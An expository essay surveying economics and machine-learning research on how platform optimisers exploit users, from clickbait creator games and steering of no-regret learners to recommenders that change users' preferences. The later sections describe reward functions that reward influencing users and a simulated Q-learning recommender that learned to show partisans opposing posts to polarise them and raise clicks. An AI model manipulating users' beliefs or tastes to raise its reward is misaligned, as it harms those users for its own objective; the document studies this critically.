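In an interview in *Addressing the "Cursed Equilibrium" of Social Media Algorithms* (Rand and Hendrix, 2025), Cristiana Firullo, a doctoral student at Cornell University, describes a version of this error on her own Instagram feed. She had an eating disorder, and when she opened the app for entertainment, it showed her little except exercise and healthy recipes. She says that people who watch out of obsession send a stronger signal than people who watch for pleasure. The algorithm can't tell the two apart, so it supplies more of the same, which feeds the obsession and strengthens the signal. Moderators can't easily help, because each video is harmless by itself and the damage comes from seeing one after another.

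Firullo calls the result a cursed equilibrium. In the interview, Rand explains the term as a feedback loop, but its original meaning is narrower. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) defines it for games in which players have private information. Each player correctly predicts how often the others take each action, but underestimates how much those actions depend on the others' private information. Bidders at an auction who make this mistake overpay, because they overlook that their rivals' low bids reflect unfavourable information about the item's value.

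The definition fits Firullo's case if the user's private information is her motive for watching. Suppose that 80 of 100 users are in good health, and each of them watches a diet video one time in four and gains 1 from it. The other 20 have an eating disorder, always watch, and lose 2. The platform correctly expects 40 views. If it assumes that watching is unrelated to motive, it will attribute 80% of the views to healthy users and value the average view at +0.4. In fact, each group supplies 20 of the views, and the average view is worth −0.5. The error grows if the platform shows the next diet video only to the 40 people who watched the last one, because the users with an eating disorder will then supply 20 of the 25 views, and the average view will be worth −1.4.

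*Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities* (2023) uses depression as an example of the same process. Treating every repeated behaviour as an interest is harmless for most people, but a recommender that does this will offer increasingly specific material about depression to one user just as it offers increasingly specific taco recipes to another.

Firullo attributes the misalignment to algorithms that are too crude, not to intent, and argues that platforms would gain from fixing them because happy users come back. That is plausible for a company like the pantry maker. But if a company earns more from obsessive viewers than from contented ones, an algorithm accurate enough to identify vulnerable users, as Williams and Carroll's models did, might make things worse.

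### Creators who chase the ranking

So far the content has been given, and the platform has only chosen among what exists. On most platforms other people make the content, and they make what the ranking rewards. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this as a game between creators. Each of them makes one item and decides how much quality to put into it and how many tricks, such as a sensational headline. Quality and tricks both raise engagement. Quality pleases the user and tricks annoy her, but tricks are cheaper to produce. In the simplest version,

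engagement = quality + tricks

user's payoff = quality − tricks/t + b

creator's cost = quality + c × tricks.

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, b is what she would get from an item made with no effort, and c is less than 1. The creators choose first, and the platform then shows the user the most engaging of the items she would accept, which are those that give her at least her outside option of 0. The creator of that item earns 1, and the others earn nothing but still bear their costs. Quality and tricks can also stand for span and moreishness, in which case the creators determine the span and moreishness that Kleinberg and colleagues took as given.

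With two creators, identical users, t = 1, b = 0.5 and tricks that take no effort (c = 0), each creator adds tricks to raise engagement until the user is about to leave, which is when tricks equal quality plus 0.5. The item with higher quality is then more engaging, so the creators are in effect bidding quality for a prize of 1, and the loser does not get its bid back. No fixed bid is stable, because the rival could go slightly higher. In equilibrium, each creator picks a quality at random between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. A creator who picks 0.7 gives up 0.7 and wins the prize 70% of the time, so it breaks even on average. The same is true of every other quality in the range, so no choice does better than another.

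The platform could instead rank by quality alone, or choose at random among acceptable items. Under either rule, creators gain nothing from tricks, so we can assume they don't use them.

| Ranking rule | Average quality shown | Average tricks shown | Engagement | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0.67 | 1.17 | 1.83 | 0 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

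Ranking by engagement leads creators to produce quality, but that quality lets them add more tricks, and the user ends up with zero utility. Under random ranking, creators make no effort, yet the user is better off. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this happens whenever users are identical and b is positive, meaning that users get some value from effortless content. If b is zero or negative, users get zero utility under both rules. With two kinds of user, either rule can be better. In the examples they construct, engagement ranking is better for users when the two kinds have similar tolerance for tricks, and worse when their tolerances are far apart.

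The comparison assumes that creators have had time to adapt to each rule, so an ordinary experiment would miss the difference in welfare. If the platform gave a few users a random feed for a month, creators would keep making the same content. Every item in the engagement equilibrium above gives the user zero welfare, so those users would also get zero, and the engineers would conclude that the ranking rule made no difference to welfare.

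In the same equilibrium, items with more tricks are also higher in quality, because users tolerate a shrill headline only if the content is good enough to make up for it. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for identical users when tricks take effort to produce. With several kinds of user, it holds among items aimed at the same kind, but not necessarily across all items.

They also looked for the pattern in 2023 survey data from 1,730 Twitter users, using a tweet's anger to measure tricks and its number of "favourites" to measure quality. The correlation between the two was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Among non-political tweets in the chronological feed, it was close to zero. These correlations are weak, and favourites are themselves a form of engagement. Anger may attract favourites directly, in which case the same correlations would appear even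 if angry tweets were no better than calm ones. The data therefore add little support to the theorem, which doesn't depend on them.

In the model, ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality. This can't happen with identical users, as the table suggests. Immorlica and colleagues prove that it can happen with two creators and free tricks when there are many kinds of user with well-separated tolerances, and their simulations suggest that two kinds are enough. Suppose half the users tolerate almost no tricks (t close to 0) and the other half tolerate some (t = 0.5), with b = 1. An item with enough tricks to win the tolerant half drives the others away, so each creator must aim at one half. With fewer users to win, both creators invest less. A quarter of the time both aim at the tolerant half, and the other users find nothing they will accept. Average engagement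 is about 0.41, compared with 0.67 under quality ranking, where both creators compete for everyone.

This gives even a selfish platform a reason to reward quality, provided it can recognise quality, which is usually the difficulty. Making tricks harder is a poor substitute. If tricks take half as much effort as quality in the example with identical users, the average quality shown falls from 0.67 to 0.28, because creators put effort into tricks that they would otherwise have put into quality. The user's payoff rises only from 0 to about 0.01. Immorlica and colleagues conclude, unusually, that a platform might raise quality by publishing its ranking formula, because creators would no longer have to work out how to game it.

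Creators in this model want only to be seen. *Spiral of Silence* (2025) considers some who post toxic material and enjoy angry replies, and finds that the equilibrium then contains more toxic material. Creators' responses matter even on a platform that maximises user welfare. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2025) studies how cautiously such a platform should estimate its users' tastes. A cautious estimate is less sensitive to noise in the data but misses what is distinctive about a person. When creators adapt their work to the estimates, the platform should generally be less cautious than with a fixed catalogue. This held in the paper's experiments with film ratings and Amazon reviews, while the theoretical result applies mainly to users with popular tastes.

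### Whose preferences count?

Many economists would object to the idea that the user watches too much. She watched nine videos when she could have stopped at five, so presumably she wanted to watch nine. On this view, known as revealed preference, people's choices show what they want, and calling some of them mistakes is paternalism.

Kleinberg and colleagues reply that they are using the user's own standard. In their model, the user's deliberate side decides that five videos are enough, not the platform or the modeller. They define a preference as what a person would choose if she chose more deliberately and consciously. Her actual choices also conflict. The person who watches to the end may also add break reminders to her feed or delete her account, and if choices reveal preferences, those choices do too. A platform that follows her clicks is therefore also judging between her two sides,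 in favour of the impulsive one.

Kleinberg and colleagues draw fairly mild recommendations from the model. They want platforms to find out which content people regret, partly by asking them and partly by seeing who opts into tools such as break reminders. They don't want platforms to ban tempting content, and they reject the idea that every appeal to impulse is harmful.

Still, Kleinberg et al. assume that system 2's preferences are the person's true preferences, which is open to doubt. The pantry's owner kept a few small bags of Doritos as a compromise between her two selves, which suggests that the preferences of the self who likes Doritos count too. They concede that nobody can measure true preferences, and that automatic choices are sometimes better than deliberate ones. Surveys are also biased if people report the tastes they would like to have.

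Suppose instead that each video she watches on impulse is worth 0.5 to her, half the value of the time it takes. The harder-to-put-down feed in the first table then gives her 3 instead of 1, and the original gives her 4.5 instead of 4. Her loss from the change of feed falls from 3 to 1.5, but the original is still better for her as long as impulsive viewing is worth less to her than the time it takes. The ten thin tutorials are worse for her than the two good ones whatever value we give impulsive viewing, because system 2 made every choice in that example.

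## Exploiting users who learn from experience

Hébert and Zhong's laptop buyer knows the platform's whole policy, and Kleinberg and colleagues' user can work out what a session will be worth before she opens the app. Most people instead try things and go back to what worked. A user who learns this way doesn't need to know the platform's objective, and over many rounds she can do quite well. But her choices depend on past results that the optimiser influences, so an optimiser that plans ahead may be able to steer her. Her tastes stay fixed in these models, though a real platform may be able to change those too.

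### Regret, swap regret and habit

Suppose a user opens the same app on ten evenings and picks videos, news or music each time. After the fifth evening, the app changes what it offers.

| | Worth to her, evenings 1–5 (each) | Worth to her, evenings 6–10 (each) | Total over ten evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| News | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Music | 0 | 3 | 15 |

She watches videos on the first five evenings and reads the news on the last five, which gives her 10 + 5 = 15. Her regret is how much more she would have got by making the best single choice, in hindsight, every evening. That choice is music, which would also have given her 15, so her regret is 0. If she had watched videos every evening, she would have got 10, and her regret would have been 5.

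Swap regret is a stricter measure. To calculate it, we group the evenings by what she chose and check whether a different choice would have been better for each group. No other choice would have been better on the evenings she watched videos. But on the five evenings she spent on news, music would have given her a total of 15 instead of 5, so her swap regret is 10.

A method of choosing has "no regret" if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the payoffs. It has "no swap regret" if its average swap regret per round does the same.

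A mean-based learner mostly picks the option with the highest total reward so far, counting what each option would have given her even when she didn't choose it. For example, after five evenings, a user who starts with videos might have a total of 10 for videos and 0 for music. If music then gains 3 an evening and videos gain nothing, music overtakes videos only after the ninth evening, so she spends four more evenings on videos that give her nothing. Deng and colleagues define a mean-based learner as one who picks an option with a probability of at most γ once its total is behind another's by more than a small fraction γ of the number of rounds.

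Always picking the leader is not enough to avoid regret. Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that a predictable learner could find that whatever she picks pays 0 and everything else pays 1. She would earn nothing, although some single option would have paid at least half the time. The standard remedy, exponential weights, picks at random but favours options with higher totals. With three options and payoffs between 0 and 1, Hartline's bound on its average regret is 0.21 per round after 100 rounds and 0.02 after 10,000. Exponential weights has no regret and is also mean-based.

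### What the optimiser can always get

In one variant of the A/B game, item A is worth −4 to the user, and she must decide whether to open the app before she knows what it will show. An optimiser that could commit to a strategy would show A half the time and average 20 minutes, its Stackelberg value.

The optimiser doesn't need the power to commit if the user learns from experience. Suppose it shows A at random on 49% of evenings. Opening the app is then worth 0.08 to her on average, and staying away is worth 0. Every evening she stays away adds 0.08 to her regret, so if her expected regret over 1,000 evenings is 8, she stays away at most about 100 times. As the number of evenings grows, the share she can miss while keeping her regret low falls towards zero, and the optimiser's average approaches 19.8 minutes.

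Deng and colleagues prove that an optimiser can steer a no-regret user in almost any game. The optimiser slightly adjusts its Stackelberg strategy so that the intended response becomes strictly the best one for the user. Any other response then lowers her payoff by at least a fixed amount, so a no-regret user can't choose one often. The proof assumes only that she has no option she could always replace with a mix of the others at no loss.

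The optimiser has to know the user's payoffs or learn them. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, construct two games that differ only in the user's payoffs. Whatever strategy the optimiser uses, some no-regret user will keep the optimiser's payoff below its Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the two games. But if the optimiser knows enough about how the user adjusts her choices, it can sometimes estimate her payoffs in a small share of the rounds and steer her for the rest.

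### When it can get no more

Deng and colleagues then find three cases in which the optimiser can't beat its Stackelberg value by changing its strategy over time.

The most general case is a user with no swap regret. Take all the rounds in which she chose some option, say Left, and average what the optimiser did in those rounds. If Left were not a best response to that average, she would gain by swapping Left for something else, and her swap regret would grow. So in nearly all rounds, her choice is a best response to the optimiser's average behaviour across the rounds in which she makes that choice. The optimiser therefore earns no more in those rounds than it would by committing to that average, which by definition can't earn it more than its Stackelberg value.

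If a user has only two options, such as opening the app or staying away, having no regret means she also has no swap regret. She could change her past choices in three ways: always use the first option, always use the second, or exchange the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two changes, so if neither of those would help her, exchanging won't either. In the A/B variant, the optimiser therefore can't average more than 20 minutes in the long run, however it times its items.

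The third case is a constant-sum game, where the user loses whatever the optimiser gains. A user with no regret gets at least what the best fixed response to the optimiser's overall behaviour would give her, and in this kind of game that is enough to limit the optimiser to at most its Stackelberg value. But a platform and its user are rarely in such a game.

### Building a habit and then using it

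The optimiser can do better when there are three options and the user is mean-based. Deng and colleagues prove this with the following game. The table lists the optimiser's payoff first and uses 0.1 where they use a vanishingly small number.

| | User plays Left | User plays Mid | User plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Optimiser plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

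The optimiser would like her to play Right while it plays Bottom. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, her best response is Mid, and the optimiser loses 2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, none of her responses gives it more than 0 on average. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

The game now runs for 1,000 rounds. The optimiser plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest, while the user in each round chooses the option with the highest total payoff so far.

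| After round | Left's total | Mid's total | Right's total | What she plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | (the game ends) |

The user learns to play Left in the first half. When the optimiser switches to Bottom, Left starts to lose her points, and she stops playing it after 50 rounds. Mid has been her best choice since round 501, but the losses it would have brought her in the first half still count against it. So she plays Right for the last 450 rounds, and the optimiser gets 2 each time. Over all the rounds, the optimiser averages 0.9 per round in a game with a Stackelberg value of 0.

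By the ordinary measure, she has no regret. She gained 50 from Left, then lost it, and got 0 from Right, for a total of 0. Playing Mid or Right throughout would also have given her 0. But her swap regret is 450, because Mid would have given her 1 in each round when she played Right. The optimiser exploits this gap between the two measures.

The optimiser also has to stop at the right moment. If it kept playing Bottom after round 1,000, Mid would take the lead and the optimiser would start losing 2 per round. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies how much this timing matters when the optimiser pays the user for results. If the relationship might last anywhere between some minimum and a large enough multiple of it, the optimiser can't guarantee itself even a small percentage more than the best unchanging contract would earn. A platform that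 can predict when a customer will cancel therefore has an advantage.

In general, nobody knows an efficient way to find the best plan against a mean-based user. Deng and colleagues show that the problem amounts to steering a point through a space with one dimension per option, whose coordinates are the options' running totals. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, prove that getting arbitrarily close to the best plan is intractable, unless P = NP, against a user who always picks the option with the highest running total. But their proof relies on the difficulty of distinguishing a perfect score from one that falls a single round short. A very profitable plan would be enough for a platform, and may be much easier to find.

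### Selling and persuading

The first result of this kind was about a shop. Suppose an item is worth either 1 or 2 to a buyer each day, with equal odds, and only she knows which. The seller can charge 1 and sell every day, or charge 2 and sell on half the days on average. Either price earns the seller an average of 1 per day, which is the most it can get from a buyer who best-responds. The item is worth 1.5 to her on average, so at the lower price she keeps an average surplus of 0.5 per day.

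*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) proves that a seller can take almost the whole 1.5 from a mean-based buyer. The seller gives the item away in the early rounds and overcharges in the later ones. The buyer keeps overpaying because the bids that are now expensive have a good record from the early rounds. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to auctions with several such buyers. These auctions are hardly practical, since the charges become enormous, but they show that a buyer with no regret can still be left with nothing.

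Lin and Chen adapt the three-action game to persuasion. In their example, the optimiser knows whether the world is in state A or state B, and the user sees only a signal. For the first half of the game, signal 1 means A and signal 2 means B, and then the optimiser swaps their meanings. A mean-based user judges each signal by everything that has followed it, so the old meaning outweighs the new one for a long time. The optimiser averages about 0.5 per round, while no fixed way of signalling would earn it more than 0. A "recommended" badge could work like this if it were reliable for a year and then became unreliable.

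They also calculate how close a learning user keeps the optimiser to its Stackelberg value. If her average swap regret is 0.01 per round, then, ignoring constants, the optimiser can beat that value by up to about 0.01 but may fall short of it by up to about 0.1. The limits differ because her occasional mistakes can hurt the optimiser much more than they hurt her. If she picks something 0.1 worse for herself in one round out of ten, she loses only 0.01 per round on average, but the optimiser might lose its entire payoff in each of those rounds.

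Lin and Chen's upper limit holds even if the optimiser knows things the user doesn't. It can fail when the user has private information, as the buyer does about her own valuation. Private information protected the user in Hébert and Zhong's model, but here it can make even a user with no swap regret exploitable. Braverman and colleagues suggest that a buyer also compare her results with what she would have got by bidding as she does on days when the item is worth more or less to her.

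### Several learners, and learners with budgets

A learner is non-manipulable if, in the long run, the optimiser can't gain by varying its strategy instead of repeating the best fixed one. With one learner, a no-regret method is non-manipulable exactly when it has no swap regret. Two papers from 2026 show that this equivalence fails in more realistic settings.

*Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers a marketplace whose owner faces many sellers, each with its own learning software. In the paper's counterexample, the owner picks 0 or 1 each round, two learners each try to match that choice, and the owner earns 1 when the learners disagree with each other. If the owner picks at random, even by tossing a fair coin, chance runs of 0s or 1s pull both learners the same way, so they agree more often than not. If the owner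 alternates between 0 and 1, both learners stay close to even odds and disagree about half the time. Each learner has no swap regret, yet the owner gains by manipulating them together. The proof guarantees only a tiny gain, but it doesn't shrink with time.

Collina and colleagues also design methods that protect the learners jointly, but the learners have to compute a Nash equilibrium among themselves in every round. Collina and colleagues prove that no efficient method can give the same protection in every game unless a standard assumption in complexity theory is false. Learners with a shared secret source of randomness could avoid this problem by acting as a single player, but competing sellers may not trust each other enough, and the law often restricts what they may share.

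Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, give the learner a budget, like an advertiser with a fixed sum for the month. She can no longer guarantee low regret, because she may spend early and miss bargains later, or save and find the bargains gone. But she can still be non-manipulable. Fikioris and colleagues construct an efficient method that limits the optimiser to the budgeted version of its Stackelberg value and keeps the learner's regret low whenever the optimiser's behaviour is steady for long stretches. The two guarantees need separate techniques, because a budgeted learner can be impossible to manipulate and still do badly if she never discovers an option she could afford on average but not every time.

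They also give an example in which forgetting the past faster, an obvious remedy for the habit problem, does not prevent exploitation. A learner who uses online gradient ascent, a common method, has low regret on every stretch of rounds and so adapts quickly to change. But in a game with three options for each side, an optimiser that switches whenever the learner has fully adapted averages 1/2, which is more than its Stackelberg value of 1/3.

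### Exploited but better off

All these limits apply only to the optimiser's earnings, and the user's losses need not match the optimiser's gains. In the three-action game, the optimiser raises its average payoff from 0 to 0.9, while the user gets 0, the same as in the Stackelberg equilibrium that Deng and colleagues describe.

Guruganesh and colleagues give an example in which the user may lose. Suppose the user makes videos for a platform in return for a share of the revenue. A successful video earns 1. Moderate effort costs her 1/6 and succeeds half the time, while full effort costs her 1/2 and always succeeds. A share of 1/3 is just enough to induce moderate effort, and 2/3 is just enough to induce full effort. The platform keeps an average of 1/3 per video with either share, but she nets 0 with the lower share and 1/6 with the higher one.

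Now suppose the platform pays slightly over 2/3 for the first 500 videos and nothing for the next 500. By the time it stops paying, she has gained about 83, and moderate effort looks just as good as full effort on her running totals. Without pay, she loses less per video at moderate effort, so she switches to it and keeps working unpaid until her gain is gone. The platform earns about 417 instead of 333. She ends with 0, which is 167 worse than under a steady share of 2/3 but no worse than under a steady share of 1/3.

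In other contracts, both sides gain from the same trick. Suppose the user can choose among many levels of effort, and the higher ones create far more value, but to get them the platform would have to give her nearly all the extra value. A platform limited to one fixed share might then settle for very little effort. If it knows she will keep working for a while after it stops paying, it can afford to pay for the highest effort at first, and its best plan ends before she has lost everything she gained. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that in some games with n levels of effort, the user's payoff rises by a factor that grows with the logarithm of n. A user with no swap regret would not give the platform this opportunity, so it would stick to the fixed share and she would be worse off.

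Being non-manipulable can also benefit a user very little. In the A/B variant, a user with no swap regret limits the optimiser to its Stackelberg value of 20 minutes, but her own payoff is still 0, compared with an aligned benchmark of 4.

### When the platform knows which first impressions mislead

The optimiser in these models exploits how the user learns, but it could also choose products that give her misleading evidence. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, call such products glossy. One of their examples is a mobile game that has impressive graphics and easy early wins but later depends on in-game purchases.

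In the model, a platform offers a user one of several products at a price, and she learns about its quality by using it. She never gets bad news about a good product, but eventually gets it about a bad one. If the bad product is glossy, no bad news can arrive until the gloss has worn off. She knows that glossy products exist and correctly allows for them, but she doesn't realise that the platform can tell from the start which products are glossy, because it has watched many similar users. She therefore draws no conclusions from what the platform chooses to offer her.

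Suppose that out of 100 products, 50 are good, 25 are bad and glossy, and 25 are bad and plain. Without data on glossiness, the platform has to guess, and half of its new offers are good. With the data, it can leave out the glossy products, and two-thirds of what remains is good. It can also offer a user only glossy products, all of which are bad.

The platform's choice depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it wears off quickly, a glossy product soon disappoints the user and stops selling, so the platform does better by steering her towards products that are more likely to be good. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that data then raises both her welfare and the platform's profit. If the gloss lasts, a glossy product is safer to sell, because it hides any flaws, whereas there is a one-in-three chance that a plain product is bad and she finds out. As she uses the glossy product without any bad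 news, her belief that it is good rises from 50% towards 67%, and she will accept a higher price. In this case, data raises the platform's profit but lowers her welfare.

A larger catalogue makes this worse. If each product has a 25% chance of being glossy, a platform with two products has at least one glossy product 44% of the time, and a platform with ten has one 94% of the time. Acemoglu and colleagues find that when the gloss lasts long enough, adding products reduces the user's welfare, although more choice would normally help her.

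The result depends on the user never suspecting the platform. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that if she understood what the platform knew, she could treat any offer other than the product she already thought best as a sign of manipulation, and the platform could then make no use of its data. An earlier version of the paper, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*, says that users who soon discover and correct their mistake are in the same position as users whose products lose their gloss quickly. The model also assumes that she can't directly observe how much a product benefits her, which seems reasonable for a diet supplement or an addictive game but much less so for a kettle.

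### People and their software

The theorems about regret describe learning methods, and it is unclear how well any of these methods describes a person. Guruganesh and colleagues cite evidence that people in repeated strategic interactions behave in ways consistent with having no regret. But Hartline observes that a perfectly rational player passes this test too, which makes it a weak one. People would have to be roughly mean-based learners to be exploitable in the way Deng and colleagues describe, and there are reasons to doubt that they are. A mean-based learner gives last year's experience the same weight as yesterday's and never notices a pattern. A shop could therefore use the same introductory offer on her repeatedly, whereas many human customers learn to cancel before the full price starts.

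People may also do worse than the theorems assume. After 100 evenings, Hartline's bound still allows a user with three options to lose about a fifth of the range of her payoffs to regret, and many people make up their minds about an app much sooner. She also has to judge correctly how good each evening was for her. If she judges on impulse, she can have no regret by that measure and still be choosing badly by her considered interests.

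The theory fits software much better. Advertisers and sellers already use programs that learn to bid and set prices, and such a program may be running exponential weights. Its owner can replace it with a method that has no swap regret, though that method is somewhat slower. Lin and Chen's bounds on swap regret are larger than those on ordinary regret by a factor of the square root of the number of options, so a program with 100 options has a bound ten times as large. In some auctions the owner doesn't need such a method. Fikioris and colleagues report that a very simple budgeting rule, which raises bids after underspending and lowers them after overspending, is already non-manipulable under mild conditions.

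But the user doesn't always choose the program. Hartline notes that many online marketplaces offer algorithms as products to the people who trade there. An optimiser that supplied the user's software would not have to infer how that software learns.

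## Changing what users want or believe

The users in the previous models may learn slowly or act on impulse, but their tastes stay the same. If content can change a user's tastes or beliefs, the optimiser can also raise engagement by making her easier to please. When its reward adds up over many steps, this can yield more reward than giving her what she wants now.

### A costly first evening

Suppose a user opens a video app on two evenings. She likes documentaries and dislikes clips of people shouting about politics. She watches a documentary for 20 minutes. She watches a shouting clip for only 5, but it leaves her worried about the other political side, and by the next evening she watches such clips for 40.

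| What the app shows | First evening | Second evening | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentaries on both evenings | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Angry clips on both evenings | 5 | 40 | 45 |

An optimiser that counts only tonight's minutes shows the documentary. One that counts both evenings gives up 15 minutes tonight to gain 20 tomorrow, as long as it weights a minute tomorrow at more than three-quarters of a minute tonight.

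To change what users want or believe, the optimiser only has to detect in its data that people who saw angry clips one evening stayed longer the next. Nobody has to plan the change, and the optimiser needs no concept of politics or worry.

### When influence pays

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises the problem in general terms. The usual model of a learning system, a Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, rules for how actions change the state, and one reward function that scores each step. The paper adds the user's "cognitive state", θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can move her from one θ to another.

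A recommender trained on clicks then maximises, in effect, the sum over all steps t of

R_θt(state, action, next state),

where θt is the user's cognitive state at step t. Each click comes from the user as she is at that moment, so each step gets its score from whoever she has become by then. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. The first time, he hates it and the system scores −100. But this turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates every further dose at +100. The system breaks even after two steps and is ahead from the third.

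To say that a system influenced someone, we need to know how she would have changed without it, so Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with one that does nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it makes the user's reward functions evolve differently than they would under the policy that does nothing.

They then prove when such an incentive must appear in a simple case with two cognitive states and a change that the user can't reverse. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could before, influence is optimal over a long enough horizon, because the loss from changing her happens once and the gain recurs. In the video app, the system loses 15 minutes on the first evening and gains 20 on each later one, so the total gain exceeds the loss by the second evening. If each later evening gained only 1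 minute, the total gain would still exceed the loss from the seventeenth.

Some changes reverse. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a user whose opinion moves towards what the feed recommends but always gives some weight to her original view. On a scale from −1 to 1, suppose her original view is 0 and carries 70% of the weight, and the feed keeps recommending articles at 1. Her opinion settles at 0.3. If she gradually cuts down her use, it drifts back to 0. An optimiser that benefits from changing such a user's opinion has to keep influencing her to keep that benefit.

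Shortening the optimiser's horizon helps in some cases. It rules out influence that takes longer than the horizon, and leaves less time for other influence to make up for any reward lost at first. But a system that optimises only one step ahead will favour clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Even these can be fairly short. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a recommender from 2019 that counted rewards over 4 to 10 hours. That is long enough for the system to benefit from a user's mood, but too short to count rewards that come weeks after a change in the user's taste.

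### Better off by whose standards?

We can measure the optimiser's gain in the video example in minutes, but the user's loss depends on which of her two selves is judging. Suppose the two selves value each evening as follows, and both value being left alone at 0.

| | Evening of documentaries | Evening of angry clips |
|---|---|---|
| Original self | 2 | −4 |
| Changed self | −2 | 3 |

Two evenings of angry clips give her −8 by her original standards, when documentaries would have given her 4. By her changed standards, the clips give her 6 and documentaries would have given her −4. The aligned benchmark therefore no longer has a single value. Carroll and colleagues call this case normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best by the standards of every self the user could become.

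They compare eight possible yardsticks. The table applies each to the two evenings, assuming that only the angry clips change her tastes.

| Who judges | What the yardstick favours here | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each self judges its own evening | Documentaries | Favours influence over longer horizons |
| The self she ends up as | Angry clips | Permits any influence she later approves of |
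| The self she started as | Documentaries | Can lock her into her old tastes |
| The self she would have become without the system | Documentaries | Gives no credit for helping her improve on that |
| Each self judges its own evening, but the system may not alter how she would have changed | Documentaries | Forbids good influence too, and often all action |
| Each self judges, and the system ignores the future | Documentaries | Misses delayed harm, as with clickbait |
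| One self that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Somebody has to justify the choice |
| Every possible self must do at least as well as without the system | Leaving her alone | A single self can veto everything |

If each self judges its own evening, which seems fair, documentaries total 4 over two evenings and angry clips total −1. But each further evening adds 2 to the documentaries' total and 3 to the clips', so the clips are ahead from the eighth evening. If the final self judges, the clips score higher even over a single evening, because the changed self rates them at 3 and the unchanged self rates a documentary at only 2. Carroll and colleagues think that the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles letting the final self judge, since people rate a reply after it has affected them.

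The original self looks like a safer judge, because the system can't improve its score by changing her standards. But if she already loved angry clips when the system learned her tastes, it would keep showing them and try to revive her interest if it faded. Judging by her original self can even reward the system for changing her. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would be unhappy throughout.

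Requiring that no self loses out avoids these outcomes, but it rules out every option in the video example. The changed self objects to documentaries, the original self objects to the clips, and no mixture satisfies both.

These numbers would all stay the same if the angry clips were replaced with opera, which bored her on the first evening and delighted her afterwards. Many people would then side with the changed self. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that a different story with the same mathematics as Bob's can make the influence look desirable. The formal model doesn't determine which self should judge, and the answer seems to depend partly on how the change came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly argues that AI systems should follow "legitimate" changes in moral preferences and may ignore others, which requires understanding what caused the changes.

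*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting how much a system may shift someone's preferences, with a budget for the total change over a period and a cap on each step. This avoids choosing a single judge, but somebody still has to decide how to measure a change in preferences and estimate how they would have changed without the system. The budget alone would also restrict a shift towards opera as much as a shift towards angry clips.

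### From incentive to learned behaviour

A system has an incentive to influence a user if changing her would bring it more reward, and the ability to do so if its actions can change her. Even with both, training may not produce a policy that influences her. People often mistake evidence of one of these (the incentive, the ability or the learned policy) for evidence of another.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) defines user tampering as changing a user's preferences or opinions in order to raise later engagement. It distinguishes tampering that is "learnable" from tampering that a recommender "exploits". Tampering is learnable if the recommender has both the ability and the incentive to do it. A recommender exploits it if, in at least one situation, it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations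 had no effect on preferences. Researchers can switch that effect off in a simulation, but not on a live platform.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated their own recommender, which made 30 suggestions per session, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and received a reward of 1 for every click. The five simulated users ranged from strong left to strong right. The strong-left user, for instance, initially clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. They also built in a polarising effect, loosely based on research into real social media users. Showing a partisan a post from the other side made her more likely to click on her own side's posts, up to a limit of 75%.

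Showing the strong-left user a right-wing post loses the recommender 0.3 of a click on average. With 20 left-wing posts still to come, it gains clicks overall if the right-wing post raises her chance of clicking on each of them by more than 1.5 percentage points. A standard algorithm called Q-learning learned this strategy. It used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify which side a user was on, then showed her mostly posts from the other side in the second quarter and mostly posts from her own side after that. It did not use the strategy on the centrist, whose tastes it couldn't change, but it did use it on partisans who were not included in its training.

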